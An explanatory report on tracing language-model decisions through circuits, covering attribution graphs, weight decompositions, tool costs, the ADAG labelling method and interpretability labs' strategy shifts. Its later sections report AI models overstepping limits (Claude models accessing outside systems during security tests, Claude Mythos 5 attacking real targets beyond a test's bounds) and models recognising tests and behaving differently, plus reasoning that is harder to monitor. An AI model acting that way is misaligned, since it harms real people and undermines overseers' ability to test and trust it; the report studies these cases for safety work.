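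- Helpfulness is the average increase in prediction loss when one removes the weight. A negative value means that the model predicts better without it.

For a weight w that leads directly to a token's logit, effectiveness is

½ · w² · average of s² · p(1 − p)

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose w is 4 and s is 1. If the token has a probability of 0.5, the contribution at that position is 2. If the probability is 0.0001, it is only 0.0008, because other paths have already ruled the token out. This is why the large weight from "IN" to "utions" has so little effect. Ranked by effectiveness, the correct "E" is second among the weights from "IN", just behind "T".

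For each weight leading into a feature, Turner and colleagues calculated what the feature's activation would be without that weight, including whether it would cross its threshold. This also captures inhibition, which the co-activation correction misses. For example, one feature responds to line breaks in blocks of computer code. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but these are misleading because the direct input from position and the input through attention add up to a nearly constant amount. The most effective weights are negative ones from other kinds of whitespace, which keep the feature from responding to that whitespace.

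Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it far more. Nearly all the weights with the most effect were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

The remaining weights are still far too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765, 47.6% were helpful on average. Some of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but the clearly helpful weights still number in the tens of millions across the whole model. The researchers estimate that keeping only enough weights for 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of them, or about 8 million, which is more than twice the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping enough for 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45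 million.

Turner and colleagues conclude that the problem is the units, and that a better score would not help much. The same model can have many important connections when described using tokens and transcoder features, but few when described using other units, such as languages or parts of speech. Nobody has found units that make even this model sparse, and measuring helpfulness already takes a lot of computation at this size.

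### Is an edge an explanation?

Even without interference, an attribution graph would not be a full explanation, because it doesn't specify how to calculate each node from its inputs. It gives only the strength of each influence for one prompt. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and others distinguish it from a computational graph, which does specify those calculations, so one could run it and get the model's output.

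Two simple rules show the difference. In both, a later unit receives two inputs, a and b:

| a | b | Output of max(0, a + b − 1) | Output of a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On a prompt where both inputs are 1, the two rules produce the same output and the same graph. Under either rule, the gradient with respect to each input is 1, so each edge has strength 1 × 1 = 1. But under the first rule a strong enough input can produce the output alone, while the second rule requires both inputs. The graph doesn't show which rule the network uses, so a reader can't use it to predict what happens when a doubles and b drops to 0.

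The objection applies most directly to graphs of heads, neurons and parameter subcomponents, where gradients pass through the model's own nonlinear steps. In a transcoder graph, the transcoder's rule for each feature is known, but the original neurons may combine the same information differently. Holding attention fixed also hides how features combine to set attention scores, which depend on products of features. When the gradient does pass through attention, it can underestimate an influence if a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token.

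Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their own graphs have this limitation. They have begun to study how subcomponents interact inside MLP neurons. Early results suggest that the interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but this is far from certain.

### Combining explanations

The argument for building a global explanation from local ones depends on the adversarial test in VPD, a method for splitting weights into subcomponents. If the subcomponents in set S₁ explain the output on one input and those in S₂ explain the output on another, then a model with both sets switched on should give the right output on both inputs. Ordinary circuits don't guarantee this, because a part that is unnecessary for the first input may disrupt the output on that input when it is added for the second.

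For example, the circuit for "The princess lost" has 150 subcomponents and the circuit for "The prince lost" has 160. They share 95, so the combined set has 215. If the decomposition is robust, these 215 subcomponents should favour "her" on the first prompt and "his" on the second. One could then add more prompts about pronouns, then other kinds of grammar, and gradually cover more of the network. The combined set would grow more slowly than the number of prompts as long as the network reuses its parts.

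How much robustness this requires is an open question. Explanations with too little robustness can't be combined, but too strict a test would reject good ones. As a practical standard, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the decomposition only has to withstand the combinations researchers are likely to try.

They don't know whether their decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, which failed against a strong adversary, meets that standard. Combining two circuits might still work, because switching on the subcomponents for a second prompt is a much milder change than switching on the most harmful combination an adversary can find. With thousands of circuits, there would be many more chances for a harmful combination to occur by accident.

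## When did this become feasible, and for whom?

Explaining a single decision of a large language model became feasible in March 2025, though at first only for Anthropic, which had Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights and the resources to train a transcoder for it. Its method worked well for only about a quarter of prompts. Outside researchers could use the same method on small open models from May 2025, and they can now try it on much larger ones.

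The table shows how well each main step met the four criteria for feasibility: the model is large, its units are interpretable, the method works on any input, and interventions confirm the result.

| Date | Step | Large | Readable | Any input | Confirmed | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Critical channels in VGG-16 | Yes, for images | No | Yes | Partly | Worked on any input |
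| 2022 | "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small | No | Partly | No | Yes | Interventions confirmed each part's role |
| 2024 | Transcoder circuits in GPT-2 small | No | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Readable units |
| March 2025 | Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | A large language model |
| May 2025 | Open-source graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | No | Mostly | Partly | Left to the user | Open to outsiders |
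| January 2026 | Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B | Yes, but at the small end | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Small circuits without a transcoder |
| April 2026 | Weight circuits in a 67-million-parameter model | No | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Pieces of the model's own weights |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Haiku passes the first test because people used it for real work, but Lindsey and colleagues call it a "lightweight production model", so it wasn't the most capable model of its time. The third test is the hardest to apply. Anthropic could build a graph for any short prompt, but if the graph must also make sense to a reader, a success rate of a quarter is only a partial pass. The "yes" for neurons and weights means only that the tracing works on any input, because nobody has measured how often the result is satisfying.

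The 2026 steps passed no test for the first time. They address a different weakness, which is that a transcoder may misrepresent the model.

### Why it became possible in 2025

By 2024, researchers had units that people could interpret, effects that add up on a fixed prompt, and gradients that took little compute, but they lacked a single method that used all three on a large model.

Gradients take little compute, which matters because small units are so numerous. In Haiku, an average of 235 features are active at each token, so a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features and up to 2.8 million pairs of them. An algorithm like ACDC, which tests each connection with its own run, would need up to 2.8 million runs. One backward pass gives all the connections into one feature, so an attribution graph needs only about 2,350 passes, and a computer can do many of them at once. By default,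 *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the open-source library for building these graphs, traces up to 7,500 features in batches of 256, or up to 30 batches.

Attribution patching had used gradients since 2023, but they gave exact effects between features only in the local replacement model, where those effects are linear. This model also removed the need for a contrast prompt, because an edge measures what a feature contributed rather than how two runs differ.

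Feasibility also depended on having units that people could read. In 2024, information flow routes could already trace a seven-billion-parameter model, but only by whole attention heads and layers. Sparse feature circuits, from the same year, combined readable units with gradients that took little compute, though only in small models. Extending them to a production model depended partly on money.

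### What a graph costs

Training the transcoder is the largest computing expense. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 AI processor. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, they estimate 3,844 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the two would cost about $630 and $11,500, which many university groups could afford.

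The second CLT costs 18 times as much, although the language model is only about four times as large. One reason is that a CLT feature needs more decoder vectors in a deeper model. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, each feature has an average of 13.5 decoder vectors, plus one encoder vector. Each vector has 2,304 entries, so 2 million features need about 67 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the model itself has. The same number of features in per-layer transcoders would need only about 9 billion.

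Although a research group has to train a transcoder only once, someone must read every graph. When Anthropic announced its results in March 2025, it estimated that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each attempt took three hours and a quarter of them succeeded, each satisfying explanation would take 12 hours on average. The real figure may be lower, since researchers presumably abandon some graphs early. But each graph covers only one token, so at this rate reading the graphs for a whole page of text would be impractical.

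### What outsiders can trace

Anthropic released the method as open-source software on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of its fellowship programme, wrote the library. Decode Research built it into its website, Neuronpedia, where anyone can trace a prompt, label and group the nodes, and share the graph. Users can also change a feature's activation and check whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

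The first examples covered multi-step reasoning and the handling of several languages in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs used per-layer transcoders that Google DeepMind had already published in its GemmaScope collection, so the developers didn't have to train their own for that model.

The list of supported models has since grown. Version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* lists these:

| Model | Sizes (parameters) | Transcoders |
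|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Per-layer, and CLTs with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |

The larger models on this list are big enough for real work, so outsiders can now attempt what only Anthropic could do in March 2025. But the list shows only which models have transcoders, not how faithful the resulting graphs are. Most of the larger models have only per-layer transcoders, which tend to give longer paths and leave more of the answer unexplained. Gemma 3 also needs an experimental version of the software that is slower and uses more memory.

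Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle for small models. Gemma 2 2B runs on Google Colab's free processors, which have 15 gigabytes of memory. Users can also change this model's features on the Neuronpedia website, but for the other models they have to run the library themselves.

The weights of the most capable Claude, GPT and Gemini models are private, so only their developers can trace a decision through the network. An outside researcher who wants to know why one of these models gave a particular answer has to rely on what the model writes or ask the company to investigate.

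### Can a language model read the graph?

If reading takes most of the time, the obvious remedy is to have a language model do it. *ADAG*, which researchers at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce published in April 2026, does this for graphs of MLP neurons:

1. Trace the important neurons on every prompt in a dataset, using RelP.
2. Compute two lists for each neuron on each prompt. One records how much every token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next tokens.
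3. Group the neurons whose lists are similar.
4. Have a language model write several descriptions of each group. A second model then tries to reconstruct the group's lists from a description alone, and the description that allows the best reconstruction becomes the label.

People usually label a neuron by looking at the words around where it is active, but the causes of its activity may lie much earlier in the text. The researchers checked 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

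The grouping step has to separate neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. *ADAG* scores how similar two neurons' inputs are and how similar their outputs are, sets negative scores to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18, so a pair needs both kinds of similarity to be grouped together. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a standard clustering method. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

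To compare the automatic labels with human ones, the researchers used eight groups of neurons that people had put together for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An expert and a language model each described the groups, and a second model used the descriptions to reconstruct the lists. The score is the correlation between the reconstructed and the real lists:

| | Expert | Language model |
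|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| What the group promotes or suppresses | 0.65 | 0.81 |

On average, the language model did as well as the expert on inputs and better on outputs. However, it had 20 attempts at each description, and the researchers kept the one that scored highest on this same measure. The model also did worse than the expert in some cases. For the inputs of the "say Austin" group, it scored 0.44 and the expert scored 0.67.

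*ADAG* ran the whole procedure on questions about state capitals without human labels and found useful groups. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first token of a capital's name changed the top answer to "Texas". Switching off most of the other groups one at a time had little effect on the top answer.

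A more practical test concerned dangerous medical advice. An earlier study had found a prompt in which a user complains about "ridiculous" advice, mentions five leftover pills and is in a hurry. Llama sometimes recommended taking all five at once. *ADAG* traced about 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers then generated 50 replies to the original prompt for each change they made to a group:

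| Group | Number of neurons | Harmful replies with the group off | Harmful replies with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (for comparison) | – | 28% | 28% |
| "Pills safety redirect" | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| "Ridiculous-to-introductory" | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| "Urgent medication reminders" | 51 | 0% | 52% |

The first group, active on the word "pills", seems to protect against harmful replies, while the second, which responds to "ridiculous", seems to encourage them. Variants of the prompt support this, since they tended to produce fewer harmful replies when the first group mattered more, and more harmful replies when the second group did. Switching off the first group also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%, so some of the effect of switching it off may come from general damage to the model.

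The third group shows why the labels still need checking. Its label suggests it deals with medication, but the researchers think it helps the model follow instructions in general. Switching it off may have prevented the harmful advice by making the model less responsive to the request.

This is still an impressive result, because the method found a few dozen neurons that strongly affect a real failure, and nobody had to label them by hand. But it relied on many variants of one prompt, so it can't yet explain a single reply that someone comes across by chance. Probe prompting, the 2025 pipeline for short factual prompts, starts from one prompt and generates others about the same concepts to find which features respond alike.

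### Which tools do investigators use?

In real investigations, someone usually has to find the decision that needs explaining before making a graph. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth.

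Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Circuit tracing would not have helped with the search, which required reading an enormous amount of text. It could only have helped afterwards, to explain why a model acted as it did.

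The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in August 2026. It had deliberately switched on internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

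The institute's researchers recreated the test and questioned the model to investigate the causes. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its written reasoning and answers therefore cannot settle why it attacked. A reliable circuit could help, for instance by showing whether a representation of the targets as simulated influenced the attack. But such an attack develops over a long transcript, where circuit tracing is weakest.

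Some audits do look inside the model, but with tools simpler to use than circuits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another turns the description back into an activation. The two copies are trained together to make the new activation match the original. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output.

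A text description of an activation takes seconds to read, whereas a graph takes hours. But the description covers only what the activation contains, not how the model computed the activation or whether it affected the answer. Training rewards only reconstructing the activation accurately, so nothing directly requires the text to be true. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

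Researchers had used an even simpler tool on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. The researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The increase showed that recognising the tests had affected the results, although nobody had traced how the model recognised them.

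Researchers have used circuits to help study some failures, including the dangerous medical advice, the disguised request for bomb-making instructions that Haiku began to answer, and the long conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense. In each case, they were also studying what the method could do.

### Why the large laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call the new approach "pragmatic interpretability". The team now starts from a practical problem in AI safety, chooses a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first.

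One reason was the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, without learning whether they were useful. Tests on practical tasks then gave mixed results. For example, the team had expected detectors built from readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

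*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also lists obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. The approximation errors show no sign of going away, and models compensate when researchers switch parts off, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Most existing methods struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long reasoning and many steps of action. But newer models recognise when they are being tested and sometimes deceive people, so researchers can study problems that earlier models didn't have.

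The case of Sonnet 4.5 strongly influenced this decision. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda pointed out that subtracting one vector had worked in that case, while ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed nothing. This is a good argument for simple tools when researchers already know which concept they are looking for, but a weaker one against tracing decisions whose causes nobody has guessed. Nanda accepts this distinction and considers sparse autoencoders very good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. Nanda also gives the example of a model that puts a security flaw into important code. A company would need solid evidence of what happened and why before it could respond properly.

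Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had previously aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking them down into readable parts, but a complete account has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is working better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it in production. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

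The other reasons concern the models themselves. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so monitors that read only a model's text will miss more. Anthropic also has more real misbehaviour to investigate, including the security incidents, and Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

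Both laboratories still want to know why a model made a particular decision, but they have largely given up the idea that they must first understand the whole network. Their choices are evidence that circuit analysis is too slow and incomplete for much urgent work, but not that the explanations in the table were wrong.

Goodfire draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. Cammarata argues that the field turned to trained substitutes because it misread its early evidence for superposition. One famous example was a circuit in an image network that seemed to spread a car detector over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now believes no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it. If Cammarata is right, the approximation errors that discouraged DeepMind come from the substitutes, and researchers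 can avoid them by studying the network's own neurons.

Goodfire also expects AI agents to do much of the work, running experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale people could not manage. Cammarata reports that this approach can already explain most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. However, explaining a neuron is only part of explaining a decision, and Goodfire's published evidence comes from open models. Replying on LessWrong in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the work to transfer to the big laboratories' models but points out that outsiders can't check, because those models' designs are secret.
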